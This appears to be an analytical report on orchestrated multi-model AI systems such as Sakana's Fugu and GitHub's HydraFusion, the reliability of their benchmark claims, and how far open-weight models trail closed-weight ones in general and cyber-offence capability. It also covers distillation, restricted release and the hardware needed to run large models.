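On LiveCodeBench, the bias may favour Fugu-Ultra. Sakana fixed a fault in the test software that made some valid programs fail, then compared Fugu's results with scores that Vals AI had measured separately. Fugu-Ultra scored 93.2 in both April and June. The best worker in April was the older Opus 4.6, with 92.4, but no worker scored above 88.5 in June. Fugu-Ultra's lead on this benchmark, the largest in the June table, was only 0.8 points in April.

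LiveCodeBench Pro is a cleaner test because Sakana ran all the models itself. Fugu-Ultra scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5 there, and plain Fugu scored 0.6 points lower.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70. If Fugu-Ultra ran on the public tasks, its 73.7 must include some passes on broken ones. Nobody can tell from the totals which system benefits from the broken tasks, so a difference of 4 or 5 points between two systems is hard to interpret.

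The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the mixture of models. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% in Terminus 2, the scaffold that Sakana used for Fugu, and 83.4% (± 2.2) in OpenAI's own Codex CLI. Changing the scaffold gave GPT-5.5 about 5 points, while orchestration in Terminus 2 gave Fugu-Ultra about 4. Fugu-Ultra might also improve in a better scaffold, but these scores gave customers already using GPT-5.5 in Codex no reason to expect better command-line work from Fugu-Ultra.

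### The claim to match Fable 5 and Mythos Preview

Sakana AI compared Fugu-Ultra with Fable 5 and Mythos Preview using Anthropic's published scores when it could find them and leaderboard scores when it couldn't. When Fable 5 and Mythos Preview both had a score, it used the higher one, which makes the comparison stricter for Fugu-Ultra.

The claim does not hold on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic reports a score of 77.8 for Mythos Preview, 4.1 points above Fugu-Ultra. CodingFleet, a blog that tracks coding benchmarks, gives Fable 5 a score of 80.3, citing Anthropic's June announcement. If these figures are right, orchestration closed about half the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and 40% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which is a substantial gain for a system built from models already on sale.

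The Terminal-Bench result depends on the scaffold. Fable 5 scored 80.4% (± 2.3) on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard with the Terminus 2 scaffold, so Fugu-Ultra's 82.1 is level with it or slightly ahead. Fable 5 scored 83.1% (± 2.0) with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The CodingFleet blog lists 88.0 for Fable 5 but does not give the benchmark version or scaffold.

Sakana's claim has better support on questions with short, definite answers. *fugu blends models task by task* reports that Fugu-Ultra outperformed both Anthropic models on LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond and CharXiv Reasoning. Fugu-Ultra scored 95.5% on GPQA Diamond, missing about nine questions, so a stronger model could score only slightly higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, the summary places Fugu-Ultra ahead only of the models then available to the public, which excludes Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. On SciCode, it places plain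 Fugu just behind Fable 5.

### Later versions, and how much the workers contribute

Fugu-Ultra's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 19.5 points between the April beta and June, from 54.2 to 73.7. Over the same period, the best worker's score rose 15.8 points, from 53.4 with Opus 4.6 to 69.2 with Opus 4.8, so most of Fugu-Ultra's gain was matched by the improvement in its best worker. Fugu-Ultra's lead over that worker also grew, from 0.8 points to 4.5. That lead is less than a third of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, although Sakana AI describes its coding gains as comparable to a new generation of model.

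An orchestrated system can take advantage of such steps quickly. Sakana AI expects to spend about two weeks retraining and testing Fugu after each public release of a new frontier model. Fugu-Ultra v1.1 followed in July, and Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points over the first version, at the same price. The update brought in newer worker models, so the gain reflects both better models and any improvement in how Fugu uses them. Sakana AI also claimed that v1.1 outperformed Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning, even though Fable 5 was not in its pool.

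In September, Sakana AI released Fugu Ultra v2 and said it had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks. None of those five appeared in the June table, and one of them, SWEFish, is Sakana's internal test. The most striking result is on Chartography, a test of reasoning about visual data, where v2 scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Opus 5. On DeepSWE, which sets difficult tasks in large software projects, v2 scored 74.3. The pool did not include Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

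The lead of almost 19 points on Chartography is far larger than any lead in the June table. It might come from several models checking one another's reading of a chart, or from one specialised worker that reads charts unusually well. Customers cannot tell, because Sakana does not disclose which workers handle each request.

The main selling point of Fugu Max, the other September product, is its low price. It costs $2 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $6 per million output tokens. Sakana says the output price is 40–60% lower than that of Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. It also claims that Fugu Max scored best on six benchmarks in a comparison with frontier models at similar prices.

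### Trials outside the standard benchmarks

Sakana also tested Fugu-Ultra on AutoResearch, where a system repeatedly edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it, and keeps the changes that reduce the trained model's prediction error. Each system did three runs of 123 experiments. Fugu-Ultra finished with an average error of 0.9774 ± 0.0019, and the best single model with 0.9781 ± 0.0011. The difference of 0.0007 is well within the spread between runs of the same system. Sakana concludes that Fugu-Ultra improves both peak performance and consistency. Fugu-Ultra did have the best run of any system, but the best single model varied less from run to run.

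Other trials produced larger differences. In one, each system wrote a program to recover the reading order of classical Japanese letters, whose characters lie scattered across the page. Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 over 25 pages, where 1 means perfect agreement with an expert, and the best single model's program scored 0.642. In another trial, each system had one chance to write a program that solves Rubik's Cube. Two of the three single models wrote programs that crashed on all 300 test cubes, but each model's 300 failures came from one faulty program, which a second attempt might have fixed. The third single model's program solved every cube in an average of 19.76 moves, compared with 19.72 for Fugu-Ultra's.

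The independent evidence is informal and less favourable. Business Standard's *Japan's Sakana AI says Fugu Ultra matches Mythos on certain benchmarks* quotes Ethan Mollick saying that Fugu Ultra "does not match Fable in real use". He usually tests models on shaders and interactive scenes, which have to look and feel right. The Decoder reports that another user's browser game, built with Fugu, was worse than GPT-5.5's and needed seven or eight rounds of fixes before it ran. Several developers thought Fugu was good at code review, roughly on a par with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

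Speed and cost also varied. In one comparison, also from The Decoder, Fugu-Ultra built a clone of the game *Crossy Road* in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85. The user who ran the comparison preferred Opus's version. These are first impressions of the original Fugu-Ultra from June, mostly based on single tasks.

### HydraFusion and ARC-AGI-2

GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* aims mainly to get the same quality for less money. For each coding request, HydraFusion uses a single model, a cheap model with a stronger one in reserve, or draft and critique with a critic from another model family. GitHub compared it with Claude Opus 5 on three benchmarks, with every model at medium reasoning effort:

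| Benchmark | Score compared with Opus 5 | Estimated cost compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +4.9 points | 67% lower |
| DeepSWE | −1.5 points | 36% lower |
| CheckpointBench | −0.1 points | 65% lower |

The cost estimates include every call, even retries and discarded drafts. CheckpointBench is GitHub's internal test, made from real sessions with its coding assistant. The saving is smallest on DeepSWE, the most demanding of the three, probably because cheap models are less often good enough for its tasks.

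The scores are probably somewhat too high, because GitHub repeatedly refined HydraFusion on these same three benchmarks and then reported the best configuration. If twenty configurations were equally good and chance moved each measured score by about 2 points, the highest score would be almost 4 points too high on average. A lead of 4.9 points could therefore shrink a good deal on new tasks, but a cost reduction of two thirds is unlikely to be mostly luck. GitHub describes the results as specific to its test conditions and is using a public preview to find out how well they carry over.

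An orchestrated system led for a time on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles where the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Johan Land's system scored 72.9% on 3 February 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% nine days later. A combination of existing models can take the lead on a benchmark, but the next model from a large developer may retake it within days.

### When a second model helps

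Suppose two models each solve 70% of a set of tasks, and a selector picks one of their two answers for each task. The selector's possible gain depends on how often the models fail on the same tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of tasks, so a perfect selector would solve 91%. If both fail on the same 25% of tasks, a perfect selector would solve only 75%.

| | Independent failures | Mostly shared failures |
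|---|---|---|
| Both models solve the task | 49% | 65% |
| Exactly one solves it | 42% | 10% |
| Neither solves it | 9% | 25% |
| Score with a perfect selector | 91% | 75% |
| Score if the selector is right in 60% of disagreements | 74.2% | 71% |

With mostly shared failures, even a perfect selector adds only 5 points, and a selector that is right 60% of the time adds 1. The general rule for two equally good models is

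score = *p* + (*s* − ½)*d*

where *p* is each model's own score, *d* is the share of tasks that exactly one model solves, and *s* is how often the selector picks the right answer on those tasks. Choosing by coin toss (*s* = ½) adds nothing, however different the models are. A perfect selector also adds nothing if the models always succeed and fail together.

Unequal models make selection harder. If one model solves 70% of tasks and another solves 60%, including 8% that the stronger one fails, then the stronger one solves 18% that the weaker one fails, and exactly one of them succeeds on 26%. The selector must choose correctly on 18/26, or 69%, of those tasks to match the stronger model alone. A selector that is right on 60% of them scores only 67.6% overall. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 was more than ten points better than either of the other two workers in the table, so an unreliable router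 could lower the score a lot, which would help explain plain Fugu's poor result.

The June scores suggest that real models' failures are far from independent. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 failed 30.8% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.8% and GPT-5.5 41.4%. If these failures were independent, all three models would fail on only 5.8% of tasks, and a perfect selector would score 94%, but Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same calculation gives 84%, but Fugu-Ultra scored 50.0%.

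Either the models fail on many of the same tasks, or Fugu-Ultra often misses the right answer when one of its workers has it, and probably both are true. The published totals are not enough to tell how much each contributes. Some overlap is inevitable, because some questions are hard for every model and a broken test can reject every model's correct solution. To measure the overlap, Sakana would have to publish which tasks each worker solved.

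Besides selecting the best answer, an orchestrated system can gain by having workers correct one another, so that they finish a task none of them would have finished alone. In one of Sakana AI's examples, GPT-5.5 built a server that distributes Python software, sent it a request, received a reply and concluded that it worked. Opus 4.8 found that the reply had come from a different server, left running from earlier, and that several commands would fail on the new one. GPT-5.5 then used this report to complete the job. A system that could only choose between two finished answers might have had no correct one to choose.

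### More models or more attempts?

The server example doesn't show whether the second model had to be a different one. GPT-5.5 might have found its own mistake if a fresh copy had checked the work without seeing the earlier conversation.

Running one model repeatedly can produce the same gain as adding a second model. For example, a model that always solves 60% of tasks, never solves another 20%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time scores 70%. If it runs twice, at least one attempt succeeds on 75% of tasks, and exactly one succeeds on 10%. These figures are the same as for the two models with mostly shared failures, so a buyer would gain nothing by adding the second model instead of running the first one again. A different model is worth more when it can solve tasks that the first would never solve.

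For this reason, an orchestrated system should be compared with its best worker using the same total computation. Sakana set the workers to their maximum reasoning effort, but this does not equalise the computation, because a Fugu-Ultra plan can call up to five workers. The AutoResearch trial gave each system the same number of experiments and the same computing time to run them. It did not limit how much reasoning the models could do between experiments, so Fugu-Ultra may have used more computation than its rivals.

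TRINITY, Sakana's earlier coordinator, kept its lead over single models even when they got extra output or rounds of revision, which suggests that its gains came from more than extra computation. But on real-world reasoning questions, it did better with the same model in every role than with its full pool. Mixing models therefore didn't help on those questions, though dividing the work into roles may have. Both results come from 2025 models, and newer models may overlap more or less in ability than those did.

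A more informative test of Fugu-Ultra would run the same plans twice, once with the usual mixture of workers and once with the best worker in every step. The difference would show what the mixture adds. A third run, in which the best worker makes repeated attempts without the plans until it has spent the same amount, would show what the plans add.

GitHub's cost figures come closest to an equal-cost comparison. On Terminal-Bench, HydraFusion cost about a third as much as Opus 5. GitHub did not test whether Opus 5 could achieve more on the same budget, for example at a different reasoning effort. HydraFusion was cheaper than one standard way of using Opus 5, but there may also be a cheaper way to use Opus 5 alone.

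### Which tasks suit orchestration

Orchestration works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as it often is with software. In the formula, a good test raises *s* towards 1. This fits the June table, where Fugu-Ultra's three largest leads are all on programming benchmarks. One exception is SciCode, where Fugu-Ultra fell slightly behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

However, a good check is not enough to give an orchestrated system an advantage. AutoResearch measures every proposed change and keeps only those that help, so every system in that trial could select changes almost perfectly. Fugu-Ultra could gain an advantage only by proposing better changes, and its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. When a task supplies such a reliable score, a single strong model can also make many attempts and keep the best.

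Orchestration also works better when different models can do parts of the work separately. Code review suits this because two models can review the same program and the system can combine the faults they find. One of Sakana's early users said that Fugu found more than twenty issues where other tools found about three, but did not say how many of them were real faults rather than false alarms.

Tasks that require using a lot of text at once are hard to split, because deciding which passages each worker needs can be as hard as the original question. On MRCRv2, where the model has to pick out particular items from a very long text, both Fugu models scored below GPT-5.5. Fugu-Ultra also did no better than its best workers on τ³ Banking, where the system has to look up relevant information while talking with a customer.

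Obscure facts recalled from memory are hard to check for a different reason. If two models give different dates for a minor historical event, a third model without access to sources can only pick the date that seems more plausible. If all three make the same mistake instead, they will agree on the wrong date. Sakana ran Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so the workers could not look anything up, and Fugu-Ultra led by only 0.2 points.

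Games and interactive scenes are also hard because a program can test whether a game starts, but not whether it is fun or its movement feels right. Each worker's output can pass its own tests and the game can still feel clumsy, which may be why some of Fugu's early users liked its code reviews much more than its games.

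## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models in general capability?

Fugu's strongest workers are closed-weight models that their developers could withdraw from Sakana AI at any time, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. How long a restriction can hold back a capability therefore depends largely on the capability lag, the time until an open-weight model reaches the same level. Estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

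### How to compute a lag

The first step is to put all the models on one scale. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a pupil and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability *θ*ᵢ for every model and a difficulty *δ*ⱼ for every task. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

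*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(*δ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ))

The model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when its ability is higher by 2. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

CAISI reports the result in points. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. That 460-point lead multiplies GPT-5.5's odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

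The second step turns points into time, by finding the first closed-weight model that scored at least as high as the open-weight one and counting the days between their releases. Epoch AI publishes scores on its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Type | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed-weight | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
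| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed-weight | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed-weight | 23 April 2026 | 158.22 |

Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so the closed-weight frontier passed its level on 18 November 2025, 153 days (five months) before Kimi K2.6 was released. By the same calculation, GLM-5.1, released 13 days before Kimi K2.6, was eight months behind because it scored just below GPT-5. A difference of 1.7 points changed the lag by three months because the frontier rises in steps, so a small difference in score can change which closed-weight model was the first to surpass an open-weight one.

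The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a range from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the gap between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of this error probably shifts all the models' scores in the same direction, so their order is more reliable than the range suggests. But the estimated lag for a single model could easily be off by a couple of months.

Average lags are steadier than individual comparisons. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or 7 points. Both lags in the worked example are longer than the four-month average, which may be because the average includes models that did better or treats near-ties more generously.

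### Why the estimates differ

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same month as Epoch's estimate and found that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

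| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 46 | not tested | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
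| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| Three mathematics tests, average | 96 | 92 | 94 | 98 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on the first three benchmarks and no more than 7 points behind on the others, so the estimate of eight months depends heavily on those three. CAISI gave each of five subject areas equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. CAISI ran only some of the security puzzles and used its statistical model to estimate DeepSeek's results on the rest.

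The choice of tests is the part of this method most open to criticism, especially since CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China. CAISI says it fixed its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It also ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. These precautions make it unlikely that CAISI picked the tests to make DeepSeek look bad or ran the model incorrectly, but they don't show whether abstract puzzles deserve a fifth of the weight in a measure of general capability.

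A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about 6 points lower than the official ones. CAISI notes that it averages the puzzles differently from the official method. It treated every model the same way, so this should have little effect on the comparison between them.

The four-month and eight-month estimates are closer than they seem. On Epoch's scale, the best open-weight model in the table above scored 1.6 points higher than GPT-5, and CAISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro at about GPT-5's level. A model that scores slightly above GPT-5 has a lag of five months, while one that scores the same or slightly below has a lag of eight.

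Estimates of how far another open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, lagged the frontier range from two months or less to six months, depending on who measured and what they measured. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which did not use ARC-AGI-2 this time, judged the model, released on 16 June, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it matched GPT-5.4 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a lag of 3.4 months. Z.ai itself placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would make the lag two months at most.

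#### Public and private tests

Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or because the questions have spread across the web. *How far behind are open models* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are all or mostly secret. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed-weight model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. In spring 2026, the lag was 4–6 months on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the private ones. On both kinds, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and had grown since.

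DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on CAISI's private PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench Verified. One explanation is that it was trained on the public test's questions. However, GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed-weight model from OpenAI, had almost the same two scores, so PortBench may just be harder and separate strong models from weaker ones that look similar on easier tests. The public mathematics tests hardly separate the models in the table, which all averaged above 90%.

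Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower the scores without anyone noticing. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised its models' scores. But the LessWrong analysis suggests that the lag may be even longer on real work than on private tests, because large closed-weight developers get more feedback from business customers. The analysis acknowledges that this is speculation.

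The benchmarks also have to change over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set cannot compare all models fairly. But changing the set lets people pick benchmarks that suit their argument. In a conversation with Lambert, Florian Brand described how one side cites a benchmark that puts a new open-weight model at the frontier and the other side answers with one that puts it a year behind. He said he had done this himself.

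### The position in December 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed to keep the same scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the weights came out. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

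The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and scored 323. Raschka counted it as 177 days behind the frontier, level with Fable 5. The table lists these results beside the earlier estimates.

| Who measured | Date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average for the best open-weight models | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
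| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average since January | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

All these figures give the age of the closed-weight model that the best open-weight model has caught up with, but people who restrict a model want to know how long it will be before anyone can download its equal. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had surpassed it in Raschka's scores by 4 November, so the wait was at most 148 days, or about five months.

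Raschka counts only models that the public could use. The wait is longer if it is measured from restricted release, because Anthropic had been giving selected partners access to Mythos Preview since 7 April. Similar scores on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that Mythos Preview was roughly as capable as Fable 5. If so, its first users had access to this level of general capability about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model.

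A lag in days also doesn't show how far ahead the newest model is. Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points on 3 December, but if it had scored 400, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 on Artificial Analysis's other measure, the Intelligence Index. In June, Fable 5 had led GLM-5.2 by 9 points. The lead seems to have doubled, but Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in between. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* explains that the new version stops developers from training on most of the test, which could have widened the gap.

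How close the other new models come depends on the task:

- DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, compared with 56.3 for Claude Opus 5. With web search and the ability to run code, it scored 63.9 and Opus 5 scored 63.6, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.
- On GDPx, a set of professional tasks in fields such as finance and law, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12%, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 5.4% and GLM-5.3 2.7%, as CafeF reports from results published on 2 November.
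- Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week as Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. PYMNTS reports that the Kimi model outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

Tools can make up for missing knowledge when the answer is on the web. They seem to help less with long professional tasks, where even the best model failed most of the time and the open-weight models completed less than half as many tasks as it did.

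### How developers catch up

Open-weight models catch up partly through ordinary research. Their developers often publish their methods with the weights. Clark notes in *Import AI 465*, for example, that Moonshot promised a research paper with Kimi K3. Competitors can use those methods without repeating the failed experiments behind them. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, which makes the cost easier to justify.

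Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less computation than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, scored 4 points higher on Epoch's index after about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, one eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 was released six months after GPT-5 and came within 2 points of its score with roughly one eleventh of the computation, though Epoch marks its GPT-5 estimate as speculative. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and any computation used to generate training data with another company's model.

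Distillation supplies that data. The developer sends many problems to a stronger model (the teacher), discards the answers that fail a check, and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the rest. If the student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and the teacher solves it half the time, the student would need about 1,000 attempts to produce one good example, while the teacher would need about two. The teacher's answer is most useful if it includes all the reasoning, which is one reason developers hide much of their models' reasoning from customers.

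In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. In September, it linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot had already denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports that the accused companies denied the allegations or did not comment.

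Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders cannot check its account records. But Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and, according to GSMinfo, concluded that Chinese developers train models on answers from ChatGPT and other American systems. This supports the claim that distillation is common, but does not show how much it contributed to any one model.

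The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, because Anthropic had switched it off for much of June. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but most of Kimi K3's ability must have come from elsewhere, possibly including older Claude models.

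### Does withholding a model slow its imitators?

If a developer withholds a model, competitors cannot train on its answers. If this kind of training, called distillation, is an important part of catching up, restricted release should lengthen the lag as well as delay access to the model.

The Decoder sees signs of this in Kimi K3, which came close to the leading models on general benchmarks but did much worse at writing exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for exploits, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. The explanation is plausible, but open-weight models also lag on skills that nobody blocks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that they are about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, which is about the same as their lag in cyber capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were also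 far behind on PortBench, which tests ordinary programming.

Release schedules provide more direct evidence. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, and one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, according to The Business Times. etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026) reports that another person said the same safeguards had slowed Moonshot. Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead. These accounts are anonymous, but if they are right, protecting one model only removes its advantage over the next-best model available to distill. Developers would have to protect all their leading models to get the full effect.

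It will be hard to separate this effect from a shortage of chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a US rule from November that requires export licences for chips going to foreign data centres that would rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Overseas Nvidia chips were reportedly crucial to developing Kimi K3. If Moonshot loses access to them completely, it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more.

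A longer interval between releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model came equally close to the frontier on release. Suppose every major release is three months behind when it appears and no other open-weight model overtakes it. With six months between releases, the lag rises from three months to nine and averages six. With twelve months, it rises to fifteen and averages nine. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months but gives no calculation. Smaller updates and competing developers would keep the lag shorter. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro little more than three months after those of Kimi K3, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November while GLM-5.5 was still unfinished.

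Restricted release also has a limited effect on distillation when the developer sells a filtered version of the same model. Competitors cannot easily collect Mythos 5's exploits, but they can collect Fable 5's answers on programming, mathematics and planning. A student model that improves at these may also get better at hacking, even if its training data contains no exploits.

### What it takes to run one

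Once the weights are public, the main obstacle to running a model is memory. A computer has to keep all the weights in fast memory while it runs the model, and the space they take depends on how precisely each one is stored. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them hold 1.41 terabytes. That leaves almost no room for the text the model is working on, so a practical system needs more than ten.

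The file for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters, is about 1.56 terabytes according to CafeF, probably because some of the weights need more than four bits. Twelve H200s would be needed to hold it. CafeF describes a server with about eight Nvidia cards, which would work only if each card had at least 195 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's newer Rubin accelerator meets that requirement, with 288 gigabytes.

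Storing the weights at lower precision saves memory but can make the model worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight instead of 16, which halved the memory needed for the weights, and checked that it could still reproduce Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks. Many large models also save computation by using only some of their parameters for each word. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. This makes it faster and cheaper to run, but all 235 billion still have to be in memory because the next word may need a different 22 billion.

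Most users do not need to buy this hardware. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had so little spare capacity after unveiling Kimi K3 that it stopped accepting new subscribers within days. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to serve those customers. At DeepSeek's spring 2026 prices, a job with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost about $21 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. But open-weight models are not always cheaper. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks and more on the other two.

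Open-weight models that fit on a personal computer are weaker than the largest ones. Qwen 3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on a good consumer graphics card. Tom's Hardware gives it 20 points on the Intelligence Index, less than half of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47. But in August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. If that still holds, by the summer of 2027 a model running on a desktop computer will be able to do much of what Fable 5 could do in June 2026.

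## How far behind are open-weight models in cyber offence?

In July 2026, the UK's AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed-weight frontier in cyber offence. That is close to the estimates for general capability. But cyber offence takes several skills, and open-weight models have caught up on some much faster than on others. By the end of September, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn a browser flaw into a full exploit about as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April. Open-weight models still seem much less reliable at carrying out a long attack from start to finish.

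### Short tasks and a long attack

On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, had about the same success rate as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The tasks come in four levels. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit those with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

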